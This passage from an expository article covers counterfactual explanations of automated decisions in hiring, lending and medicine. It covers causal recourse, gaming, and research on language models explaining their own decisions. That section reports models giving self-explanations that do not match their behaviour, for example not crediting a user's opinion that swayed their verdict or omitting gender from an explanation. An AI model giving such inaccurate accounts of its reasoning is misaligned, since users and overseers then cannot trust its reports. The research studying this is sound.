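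Wilming and colleagues warn that readers may wrongly conclude that the suppressor correlates with the classifier's decision or even causally influences it. Only the first conclusion is wrong. Typing speed is uncorrelated with the score across all applicants, because the subtraction removes exactly the part of the mark that varies with typing speed. The second conclusion is right because the model does use typing speed, and would invite someone who had typed more slowly and still got the same mark. The explanation therefore describes the model correctly, although it is useless as advice to applicants.

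A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature. With a correlation of −0.8 and variances of 1 and 0.15, the suppressor's weight is 0.90 and the informative feature's is 0.44. The problem also affects other kinds of explanation, including the widely used LIME and SHAP, which score features by importance. Methods that use the covariance between each feature and the model's output correctly give the suppressor a score of zero. These results are for a linear model with two features, and Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the outcome. Nobody seems to have counted how often counterfactual explanations include suppressors in practice.

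### Features that reflect the outcome without causing it

In the typing example, a higher mark would not make anyone better at the job, because the mark reflects suitability but does not cause it. The same is true in the original hiring model, where an applicant who memorises the test answers can gain the two marks they need without getting better at the job.

Barocas and colleagues describe gaming as a special case of a wider gap between features and actions. An explanation names a feature, but a person may be able to change that feature through several different actions. An applicant can raise their mark by memorising or by learning the material, and learning might well make them better at the job. An explanation that recommends "two more marks" does not distinguish between the two.

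The improvement-focused method of König and colleagues searches over actions and judges them by their effect on the real outcome:

$$\min_a\ \text{cost}(a)\quad\text{such that}\quad P\big(Y=1\mid do(a),\,x\big)\ \ge\ \gamma$$

Here $Y=1$ means the real outcome is good, $x$ is the person's current record, and $do(a)$ means the person takes action $a$. The designer chooses the required confidence $\gamma$. Only the outcome's causes can affect it, and every action takes some effort, so the method recommends changing only causes.

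The constraint does not mention the model's decision, so why should a person who improves be accepted? If the model remains accurate after people act, its average score for them equals their probability of a good outcome, which is at least $\gamma$. Let $\eta$ be the share of them that it accepts and $t$ the score needed. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most $t$, so $\gamma \le \eta + (1-\eta)t$, which gives

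$$\eta\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma-t}{1-t}$$

With $\gamma=0.95$ and $t=0.5$, at least 90% are accepted. The best possible model remains accurate in this sense when people change only causes and no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once. When people change effects, its accuracy can fall sharply. In a simplified version of the Covid example, 95% of the visitors turned away for their symptoms are infected. After they all take cough drops, the model admits them all and is right about only 5%.

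König and colleagues compared their improvement-focused method with ordinary counterfactual explanations in four simulated settings where they knew the true causes. The table shows how many people had a good real outcome after following the advice, and how many were accepted by other models fitted to the same kind of data. The improvement-focused method had a target of 95%.

| Setting | Method | Good outcome | Accepted by refitted models | Average cost |
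|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features are causes | Counterfactual | 41% | 60% | 3.08 |
| All features are causes | Improvement-focused | 95% | 99% | 4.08 |
| One feature is an effect | Counterfactual | 17% | 67% | 2.28 |
| One feature is an effect | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 3.32 |
| Programming skill | Counterfactual | 0% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Programming skill | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
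| Covid screening | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Covid screening | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

In the programming setting, the counterfactual explanations recommended only changes to people's GitHub profiles, such as more commits, and nobody became a better programmer. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or gaining more experience. The difference is partly due to the costs that König and colleagues assigned. They set the cost of a unit of experience at 5 and the cost of a commit at 0.0001, so a search for the lowest-cost change was bound to choose commits.

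When every feature was a cause, the counterfactual explanations could not recommend changing the wrong feature, yet only 41% of people had a good outcome. The recommended changes moved people just across the decision boundary, where the model's predicted chance of a good outcome is roughly even.

Suppressing symptoms may stop getting people in once the model is refitted on data from people who followed the advice. Every refitted model in the Covid row accepted the people who had suppressed their symptoms, but those models were fitted without such data. When König and colleagues refitted the model in the simplified Covid example on equal numbers of records from before and after people acted, it rejected everyone without a vaccination, whatever their symptoms.

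### Changes that spread to other features

Even if a feature is a cause of the outcome, changing it may change other features too, as it did for the hiring applicant who gained experience by moving to another firm. The recommended changes may then be unnecessarily large, or not enough. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrate unnecessary changes with a borrower who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone for whom

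$$\text{salary} + 5\times\text{savings}\ \ge\ 225{,}000$$

The borrower reaches 200,000. A counterfactual explanation could recommend earning $25,000 more or saving $5,000 more. But suppose that people in this borrower's position save 30% of their salary, as in the structural equation

$$\text{savings} = 0.3\times\text{salary} + U$$

A structural equation describes how a quantity is produced from its causes. Here, $U$ stands for everything other than salary that affects this borrower's savings. To predict the effect of a pay rise, the lender first solves for $U$, which is 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. It then raises the salary by $\delta$ and recomputes the savings with the same $U$. Savings go up by $0.3\delta$, so the total goes up by $\delta + 5\times0.3\delta = 2.5\delta$. A rise of $10,000 is enough, which brings the salary to $85,000 and savings to $28,000. The recommended rise of $25,000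 was two and a half times as large as necessary.

Spreading effects can also cancel the benefit. If typing speed itself affects the mark, an applicant who follows the advice to type more slowly reduces the penalty by $k$ for each unit of speed, but also lowers the mark by $k$ on average, so the score stays the same. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a farming team that follows advice to plant rice at a higher altitude. If every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C, the predicted yield may not improve.

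They prove that, except in special cases, acting on the listed features produces exactly the record described only if those features don't affect any others. The borrower could keep the other features the same, for example by spending all the extra salary, but that would be perverse here. Keeping a feature the same also often takes effort that the distance function does not count.

The proposed remedy is to search for the set of actions that takes the least effort, using the structural equations to work out the record that results. This also handles features that can change but that nobody can set directly, such as a credit score. "Raise your credit score" is advice about the wrong feature even if a higher score would secure the loan, because the borrower has to act on something that affects the score, such as salary or savings.

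In a test on German credit data, the standard method recommended that a 32-year-old man wait six years. The causal method recommended that he wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. Across 50 rejected people, the standard recommendations required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. The causal method was certain to do better, because it finds the action that takes the least effort under the same causal model the researchers used to evaluate both methods. That model's equations came from linear regressions on the data, and the test does not show whether they were right.

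The main objection to causal recourse is that the true causal model is rarely known. Karimi and colleagues accept this but reply that the objection applies to any method that recommends actions. Someone who reads a counterfactual explanation as a list of things to do also relies on a causal model, usually a false one, in which either no feature affects any other or people can keep the other features fixed without effort.

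A second reply is to require less causal knowledge. One version of König and colleagues' method needs only the causal graph, which shows what affects what but not by how much. It estimates an action's effect on a group of people who share the features that the action doesn't affect. This builds on Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*. The estimate is less specific to the individual, and the method still assumes that there are no hidden common causes, which is hard to test. König and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that research on causal inference will make graphs easier to obtain. They also list vaguely defined outcomes, as in hiring, as an unsolved problem.

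The graph alone does not determine what pay rise, if any, would be enough for the borrower. If the only better-paid jobs are in an expensive city, each extra dollar of salary might reduce savings by 20 cents. The arrow from salary to savings would be the same, but an extra dollar of salary would add $1 - 5\times0.2 = 0$ to the total, so no pay rise would be large enough. A lender that knows only that a higher salary never reduces savings can still be sure that a rise of $25,000 will be enough, though it may be more than the borrower needs.

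### Features that a person cannot use

Some features have a real effect on the decision but offer a particular person no way to change it. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measure this with the share of possible changes to a single feature that lead to the decision the person wants:

$$\mu_j(x)=P\big(f(x+a)=1\ \big|\ a\in A_j(x)\big)$$

The set $A_j(x)$ contains every change that person $x$ could make by acting on feature $j$, including any effects on other features. A score of 1 means every change to the feature works, and 0 means that none does.

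The hiring applicant has 3 years of experience, a mark of 6 and 2 years in the current job. Suppose experience can rise to 12 years and the mark to 10, in whole numbers. Eight of the nine possible increases in experience lead to an invitation, so experience scores 8/9. The exception is 9 years, where the 12-point deduction for more than 8 years of experience brings the applicant's score back down to 18. Marks of 8, 9 and 10 are high enough but 7 is not, so the mark scores 3/4. Further years in the current job score 0, because the model counts only the first two.

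The score depends on the range of changes allowed, and it treats a nine-year wait the same as a one-year wait. Cheon and colleagues suggest a version that accounts for how hard each change is to make.

Cheon and colleagues used the score to test the explanations that American lenders commonly send to refused applicants. These are mostly feature-attribution explanations, which list the features that contributed most to the decision according to a method such as SHAP or LIME. The researchers generated lists of up to four features for three credit datasets, which they had simplified to check every possible change. The results below are for logistic regression, as percentages of refused applicants.

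| | FICO home equity | German credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change leads to approval | 22.2 | 7.4 | 15.6 |
| Changing one feature can be enough | 41.0 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| Only changing two or more features works | 36.8 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| LIME list has no feature that works alone | 92.7 | 91.7 | 65.5 |
| SHAP list has no feature that works alone | 77.3 | 100.0 | 46.8 |

Cheon and colleagues use the term "reasons without recourse" for lists in which no feature, changed alone, would gain the applicant approval. Such lists are partly due to the models. In the FICO data, 59% of refused applicants could not have gained approval by changing any single feature, so no list could have included one that worked. SHAP listed a feature that worked alone for 22.7% of refused applicants, just over half of the 41% for whom one existed. In the German data, it listed none for any refused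 applicant, although one existed for nearly three quarters of them. Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, helped only a little in the FICO data, where 70.3% of the SHAP lists still had no feature that worked alone.

The test is also strict when someone needs to change two or more features together. A list that included the right pair would still fail, because neither feature works alone.

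These figures are weak evidence of how often counterfactual explanations fail. A valid counterfactual names a change, or a combination of changes, that reverses the decision, so it cannot name a feature that has no effect on the model's output. It can, however, name a feature that the person is unable to change. In a small example from the same paper, a lender's most accurate model approves only people who are under 60 and have savings of at least $60,000. A 65-year-old with enough savings could receive a valid counterfactual explanation that being younger would reverse the decision. If the search is not allowed to change age, it finds no counterfactual.

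Cheon and colleagues propose that lenders withhold the explanation when no action can reverse a refusal, and notify developers or regulators instead. This would spare people pointless effort, but the 65-year-old would not learn that age was decisive, which they would need to know to complain. It would be better to give applicants the reason and tell them plainly that they cannot change the result.

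### Counterfactuals without support in the data

A counterfactual can also change a feature because of a quirk in the model. A complex classifier may contain small regions where it predicts "approve" even though the training data has no approved applicants nearby. If a rejected applicant is close to such a region, the nearest counterfactual may lie inside it, and the explanation will list the feature changes that lead there.

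In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019), Laugel, Lesot and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a real training case that the model correctly puts in the same class, without crossing the decision boundary. Counterfactuals in a pocket with no such training case are unjustified. To find them, Laugel and colleagues drew many random points around a case, out as far as the nearest correctly classified training case of the other class. They linked neighbouring points with the favourable prediction into chains and checked whether each chain reached a real case, widening the search if necessary.

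They ran this check on four datasets, mostly with random forests. They counted a case as at risk if it had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. Depending on the dataset, between 29% and 81% of cases were at risk. The 81% was for data on reoffending, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. But a case could count as at risk even if very few of its nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. In a dataset on iris flowers, 41% of cases were at risk, though only 0.05% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

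A search algorithm may also miss the pockets. Laugel and colleagues tested three algorithms on cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the iris data, 30% to 37% of the counterfactuals the algorithms returned were unjustified, compared with 2% to 6% on the reoffending data. The algorithm that did best tried to change as few features as possible. Laugel and colleagues suggest that its counterfactuals were further from the original case and so more likely to be outside the pockets.

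Justification is a weak requirement, because the path may run through regions with no data. A logistic regression has a single region of approval, so all its counterfactuals are justified, including one in which an applicant has 200 years of experience. The classifier in the typing example is also linear, so every counterfactual in which an applicant types more slowly is justified, even though typing speed is irrelevant to the job.

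## Counterfactual explanations that language models give for their own decisions

A search algorithm may return a counterfactual that is absurd as advice, but it can always run the model on the altered case and discard the counterfactual if the decision stays the same. Someone who uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can instead ask the model what would have changed its answer. The model writes its reply as it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, without being run on the altered case. If it has just rejected a job applicant, "with one more mark I would have invited you" is a likely reply even if the model would still have rejected the applicant with one more mark.

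Direct errors by the model standard are rare when a search checks its results, but they can be common when language models explain their own decisions. It is easy to expose one by giving the altered application to the same model in a new conversation and checking its decision. The conversation has to be new because the earlier decision could otherwise influence the later one.

Language models also typically make a different kind of error. The algorithm that recommended less exercise to an overweight patient was probably faithful to a model that had learned an odd pattern. A language model, trained on a great deal of text about exercise, would probably recommend more of it. That is good advice by the world standard, but more exercise might not change the model's own prediction.

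### Valid or minimal, but seldom both

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models predicted whether a person earns over $50,000 from their age and education, whether a house costs over $1.5 million from its area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and whether a patient has heart disease from their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs. The researchers recorded each model's decision on every input, so they knew exactly where its decision boundary was.

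They then asked the model to revise each case so that its answer would have been the opposite. One version of the request stopped there. The other asked for the smallest change that would do it, and explained how to measure the distance between two cases $z$ and $z'$ with $p$ features:

$$d(z,z')=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k-z'_k|}{\text{range}_k}$$

For example, bedrooms run from 1 to 5, so one extra bedroom is a quarter of the range. With four features, that moves a house by a distance of 0.0625. A valid counterfactual $z'$ overshoots by the excess distance $d(z,z')-d(z,z^*)$, where $z^*$ is the nearest case that actually gets the other decision. The table averages the results over the seven models.

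| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any change** | | | |
| Flips the decision | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Excess distance when it does | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Is the nearest valid case | 8.5% | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| **Smallest change** | | | |
| Flips the decision | 36% | 20% | 27% |
| Excess distance when it does | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Is the nearest valid case | 18% | 12% | 14% |

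When any change that altered the decision was allowed, the models chose large changes that were likely to work. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house on the list, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. Similarly, an employer could truthfully tell the hiring applicant that 12 years of experience and a mark of 10 would have brought an invitation, since the score would be 28. But the applicant needs only one more year of experience.

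When the models had to find the smallest change, nearly three quarters of their counterfactuals were false. Claude Sonnet 3.7's counterfactuals flipped its decision in 67% of the income cases, while those of the two DeepSeek models did so in only about 10%. The models mostly made tiny edits, which changed the decision only when a case was already close to the decision boundary.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the failures. Rewording the request in 20 ways made little difference to Llama's results. Llama's decision boundary was also stable, since 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed every time when the income question was asked in 50 different ways. Difficulty calculating distances didn't explain the strongest models' failures either, since o3 always picked the closest of four houses in a separate test.

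The most likely cause is that the models did not consider their own behaviour at all. Mayne and colleagues examined 30 passages of written reasoning from one DeepSeek model and found no explicit attempt to predict what it would decide. It relied on general knowledge, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price. Instructing it to predict its own answer for at least five candidates raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

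These errors occur when answers go unchecked, and a search would avoid them. The researchers' record of decisions contains the nearest valid counterfactual for every case, and anyone who can run the model a few thousand times can compile such a record. With more features, there are soon too many combinations to run, but testing a single proposed counterfactual still takes only one run.

### Evidence from 2026

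Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on the leading models of 2026. The nearest replication, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), used older models and longer texts. The researchers asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit film reviews and short logic problems as little as possible while changing the model's own classification of them. Success ranged from 3% for the smallest model to over 96% in the best cases, and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

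This looks much better than 20% or 30%, but a minimal edit to a text is easier to achieve. In an example from the study's prompts, a "dull, predictable" film becomes an engaging and enjoyable one, which changes only a few words but moves the review far over the boundary. Kalyvas and colleagues measured closeness to the original text, so their results do not show whether the models could locate the boundary.

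Asking the models to first list the words behind a decision and then edit only those words usually made the edits smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked as relevant. But it also lowered the largest Qwen model's success rate on film reviews from 94% to 83%.

Results on medical questions were closer to those of 2025. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six mostly small or older models for the smallest realistic change to a patient's case that would make a different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded, and in 57% of the failures the model's answer did not change. In one case, GPT-4o mini changed a young man with inflamed intestines to a young woman, then gave the same answer as before. The test was hard because the researchers always took the first other option on the list as the target, however remote, and required the change to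 be plausible and limited. Two of the six models judged plausibility, and GPT-4o mini made 837 of the 900 judgements, including many on its own attempts.

Researchers have asked more recent models the simpler question of whether a given change would have altered their answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) showed models their own replies to prompts that contained a hint, such as the user's opinion, and asked whether removing the hint would have changed the reply. It would have done so in half of the cases. Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered no, and recognised none of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its verdict on a personal dispute. Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that saw the same conversations, recognised 32% of those cases.

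Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, found a similar weakness in eleven frontier models. They asked each model to name any supplied information on which its answer depended, and checked by removing a user's suggestion and asking again. They scored the models by balanced accuracy:

$$\tfrac12\Big(P(\text{credits it}\mid\text{it mattered})+P(\text{does not credit it}\mid\text{it did not})\Big)$$

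The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing would score 0.50. Nine of them credited the suggestion in at most 31% of the cases where it had mattered. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference.

Training can at least partly fix this weakness. Zhou and colleagues trained four open models on statements corrected by this removal test, and the models' balanced accuracy rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. The training supplied the comparison that a model does not make when it just writes an answer.

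### Forecasting a model's decisions from its explanation

An explanation can be useful without locating the boundary. Simulatability is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's decisions on new inputs. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This policy is poor, but if the explanation is accurate, a reader can predict every refusal.

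Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used simulatability to test 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a changed version of the question, and forecasts the answer to the changed version. It makes one forecast without the explanation and one with it. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

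$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. It is 1 if the explanation makes every forecast correct, and negative if it makes forecasts worse.

The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. In six of the datasets, each pair was two records that differed in at most two features. Five predictors made forecasts, and the researchers averaged the results. They called an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it.

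| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains between 11% and 37%. The gain varied widely by subject, from 43% on diabetes to 6% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations did harm (−30% for Gemma 3 12B).

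Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found that explanations helped both humans and models predict a model's behavior on yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. A weaker predictor gained about twice as much as a stronger one, which already predicted better without explanations.

The highly misleading rate is a rough measure. It includes cases in which the predictors would have been wrong anyway, and some in which the model under test answers too inconsistently for any explanation to make its answer predictable. It also excludes explanations that misled only three or four of the five predictors. But chance alone cannot explain the rate. GPT-5.2's predictors were wrong 18% of the time, and if their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong in about one case in 5,000 instead of one in 13.

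### Why both results can hold

Suppose a language model decides exactly as the hiring formula does. It rejects the applicant with 3 years of experience, a mark of 6 and 2 years in the job, and explains that a mark of at least 7 was needed. The applicant actually needs 8. A predictor then forecasts the decision for the ten other whole marks from 0 to 10. Without the explanation, it might always forecast rejection, which would be right for seven of them. With the explanation, it is right for nine. The gain is (0.9 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or 67%, well above that of any model in the study. But the one wrong forecast is for a mark of 7, the mark the applicant would aim for after reading the explanation.

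Forecasts can also improve for reasons that have little to do with the boundary. In Mayne, Kang and colleagues' study, predictors who saw no explanation expected the answer to change too often. When the answer stayed the same, they predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% after reading the explanation. It is useful for an applicant to learn that a change would make no difference, but this doesn't tell them how much change would be enough.

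Much of the information in the explanations was not specific to the model that wrote them. The researchers replaced some explanations with ones that a model from another family had written for the same answer. For the top three models in each family, the average gain was 30% to 36% with their own explanations and 28% to 33% with the substitutes. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some private knowledge of themselves. If so, that knowledge accounts for only about a tenth of the benefit. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction when they trained two models to predict both themselves and each other. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that frontier models' predictions of their own behaviour matched the behaviour of smaller models about as well.

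General knowledge of this kind is enough to tell a reader which considerations matter and in which direction. It is also enough to give a safe counterfactual, such as the largest house on the list, but not to find the smallest change that would alter the decision, because that depends on the particular model.

### Which errors are direct and which are indirect

A self-generated counterfactual that does not flip the decision is a direct error by the model standard. If it changes the right feature by too little, as many of the small edits in the 2025 study did, a larger change in the same direction may work. Changing the patient's sex was a worse mistake because that feature had no effect on the answer.

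The largest house on the list is a valid counterfactual, so it is not a direct error. But an owner may conclude from it that their house needs more floors and bathrooms, when a larger area alone would be enough. This resembles an indirect error, except that the false belief is about features in the explanation.

In Zhou and colleagues' test, crediting a suggestion that made no difference corresponds to a direct error, because it points the reader to the wrong factor. Omitting a suggestion that did matter corresponds to an indirect error if the reader concludes that the model reached its answer without it.

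The highly misleading explanations include both direct and indirect errors. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The explanation did not mention gender, so a reader would naturally conclude that gender was irrelevant, which is an indirect error. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Such omissions were not the general pattern, however. In the income task, explanations were more likely to be highly misleading when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age.

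## Why a true counterfactual can create false beliefs about other features

The hiring applicant with 3 years of experience, a mark of 6 and 2 years in the current job needs one more year of experience. If the applicant gains that year by moving to another firm, the score will be 17 instead of 20. Everything the employer stated was true, but the applicant may not know that time in the current job also counts, and so may see no reason to stay.

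Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem in lending, with a model that uses income and length of employment. A refused borrower who learns that a higher income would have been enough may find a better-paid job. But changing jobs resets their length of employment, so they may still not qualify. People also change features the explanation omits for reasons unrelated to the loan. Someone who follows the lender's advice to earn more and pay off debts may also change careers in the meantime.

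Barocas and colleagues trace such failures to four assumptions that providers of explanations rarely state or justify:

- A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action.
- The spread of values in the training data is enough to compare changes in different features.
- The decision has no bearing on the rest of the person's life.
- The model is stable and monotonic, and has only two outcomes.

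Assuming that there are only two outcomes can create a false belief even if the borrower changes nothing else. Lenders also set interest rates. A borrower who learns that a higher income would have secured a loan may not realise that the loan would have had a high rate. She may conclude that she cannot get a better loan, when a lower rate might have required her to reduce her debts instead.

### Five beliefs about what the employer left out

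The job applicant could draw at least five conclusions from the employer's silence about the test mark and the time in the job. The table shows whether each one is true of the model.

| Belief about the omitted feature | Mark of 6 | 2 years in the job |
|---|---|---|
| It is satisfactory | False: two more marks would also bring an invitation | True: further years add nothing |
| It does not matter | False: each mark adds a point | False: one year less costs 3 points |
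| It may change freely once experience reaches 4 years | False: a mark of 5 gives a score of 19 | False: 1 year in the job gives 17 |
| It is less important than experience | Depends on the measure | Depends on the measure |
| It offers no other route to an invitation | False: a mark of 8 gives 20 | True: no number of years is enough |

The same belief can also be true for one applicant and false for another. An applicant with 1 year of experience, a full mark of 10 and 2 years in the job also scores 18, and would receive the same explanation. This applicant would be right to believe that the mark is satisfactory and that more experience is the only route, but moving to another firm would still be a mistake. Neither applicant can tell from the explanation which beliefs are true.

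These beliefs are connected, but correcting one does not always correct the others. If a feature did not matter, changing it would not affect the outcome. However, an applicant may know that the employer values loyalty and still change jobs because they believe an extra year of experience leaves some margin. A list of the features the model uses would not prevent this mistake.

The belief that omitted features may change freely resembles a valid inference in logic. If "all squares are red" is true, then so is "all large squares are red". But adding a condition to a true counterfactual can make it false. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, give the example of someone who would have got a loan with an income of €100,000, but not with that income and a conviction for serious fraud. In the hiring model, the applicant gets an invitation with 4 years of experience,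 but not with 4 years of experience and 1 year in the job. Adding a mark of 9 as well brings the score back to 20.

A reader may also apply the explanation to other people. Suppose the applicant tells a friend that this employer wants 4 years of experience. Marks are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and years in the job are recorded as none, one, or two or more, so there are 33 possible records with 4 years of experience. Only seven of them lead to an invitation.

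Asher and colleagues call a decision overdetermined when more than one minimal change would reverse it. For such a decision, it is false to believe that there is only one way to reverse it. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, describe a card payment that a bank's system flags because it took place abroad, at a casino. If removing either fact alone would have let the payment through, each fact correctly explains the decision on its own.

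Overdetermination also lets a provider hide some of the reasons for a decision. In another of Asher and colleagues' examples, a bank tells a woman who earns €50,000 that she would have got a loan if she had earned €100,000. This may be true even if the bank would have lent to a man who earned €50,000. She would then try to double her income without learning of the discrimination.

### Is the named feature the most important one?

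The belief that the named feature matters most is harder to check, because "important" has several meanings. The table compares the hiring applicant's features by three measures of importance, with experience limited to 12 years and marks to 10.

| Measure | Experience | Mark | Years in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost with one unit less | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Points in the current score of 18 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
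| Most points the applicant could still gain | 10 (at 8 years) | 4 | 0 |

Experience can add at most 10 points, because the 12-point deduction applies beyond 8 years. It ranks first only by this last measure, and the search used none of the three. The search returned experience because one year was a smaller change than two marks in its units. Barocas and colleagues point out that a year of employment may be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The two lenders could then give the same person different explanations, and the person might wrongly conclude that they care about different things.

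Some readers do not distinguish counterfactual explanations from explanations of feature importance. In the study behind *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for ordinary users, participants saw pairs of cases with the differing features highlighted. Some could not tell this apart from a display that highlights the features that matter most to a prediction. The two can highlight different features. In an example from *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023), the counterfactual explanation of a hiring decision names the programming language Python, although other features have higher importance scores. Changing those other features might not change the decision, just as more years in the job would not help the hiring applicant.

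A true counterfactual explanation can hide the main reason for a decision. *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a hypothetical bank that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mostly because of age. The applicant would have got the loan if they had been 5 to 10 years younger, or if they had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. The bank gives the explanation about debt and income because the applicant can act on it. The applicant is then likely to think that the bank refused the loan because of their finances.

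Readers have some reason to expect an explanation to name the most important features, because American credit law forbids lenders from leaving a principal reason out of a refusal notice. One method in the official guidance is to find the factors where the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. Suppose people who only just pass the hiring model average 3 years of experience, a mark of 9 and 2 years in the job. By this method, the reason for the applicant's rejection is the mark, which is 3 points below that group's average, but the counterfactual explanation names experience, where the applicant matches the average exactly.

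### What a cooperative speaker would have mentioned

The conclusions readers draw from what an explanation omits are often reasonable by the standards of ordinary conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice described those standards in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that people in a conversation normally assume that the others are cooperating. They expect speakers to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), avoid falsehoods and unsupported claims (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear and brief (Manner). Listeners use these expectations to work out what a speaker implies but doesn't say, which Grice called an implicature.

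In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who is applying for a philosophy job, and mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher must know more, and must know that the reader wants to hear about philosophy, so the reader concludes from the omission that the pupil is no good at it.

The job applicant can reason in much the same way. The employer knows how it made the decision, and the applicant wants to know what would have changed it. The applicant can therefore assume that a cooperative employer would have mentioned staying in the job if that had been a condition, and conclude from the omission that it wasn't. An omission from a reference suggests a fault because readers expect praise there, but they expect a rejection letter to list faults, so an omission from one suggests that nothing is wrong.

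This reasoning assumes that someone chose what to mention with the applicant's needs in mind. Grice's definition of an implicature also requires a speaker who has certain thoughts and expects the listener to work them out. A search algorithm has no such expectations. It left out the mark because a change of two marks counted as a greater distance than a change of one year. The applicant reasons correctly, but from a false assumption about where the explanation came from.

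Grice noted that an implicature can be false even when the speaker's words are true. He distinguished speakers who openly refuse to say more from those who quietly say too little and are therefore "liable to mislead". He also observed that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words. The employer could have written: "One more year of experience would have been enough, provided you stayed in your current job. Two more marks on the test would also have been enough." The first sentence cancels the suggestion that time in the job can change freely, and the second cancels the suggestion that only more experience would have been enough.

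### Hearing "if" as "only if"

The belief in a single route may have a more specific source in the word "if". In 1971, the linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky discussed the sentence "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars". Strictly, it leaves open what happens if the lawn stays unmown. Yet most listeners would take it that they then get nothing. This step is called conditional perfection:

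$$p\rightarrow q\quad\text{suggests}\quad \neg p\rightarrow\neg q,\qquad\text{and together they give}\quad p\leftrightarrow q$$

Here $p$ stands for mowing the lawn and $q$ for getting the money. In the hiring example, $p$ is one more year of experience and $q$ is the invitation. An applicant who perfects the conditional concludes that they won't be invited without the extra year, and so stops practising for the test.

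A counterfactual explanation, by definition, holds all other variables constant, and ignoring this condition leads to false beliefs. The applicant will not be invited without more experience if their mark and time in the job stay the same, but a different mark could get them invited without it. Ignoring the condition in "if $p$, then $q$" leads to the other mistake, the belief that the extra year will be enough even after a change of job.

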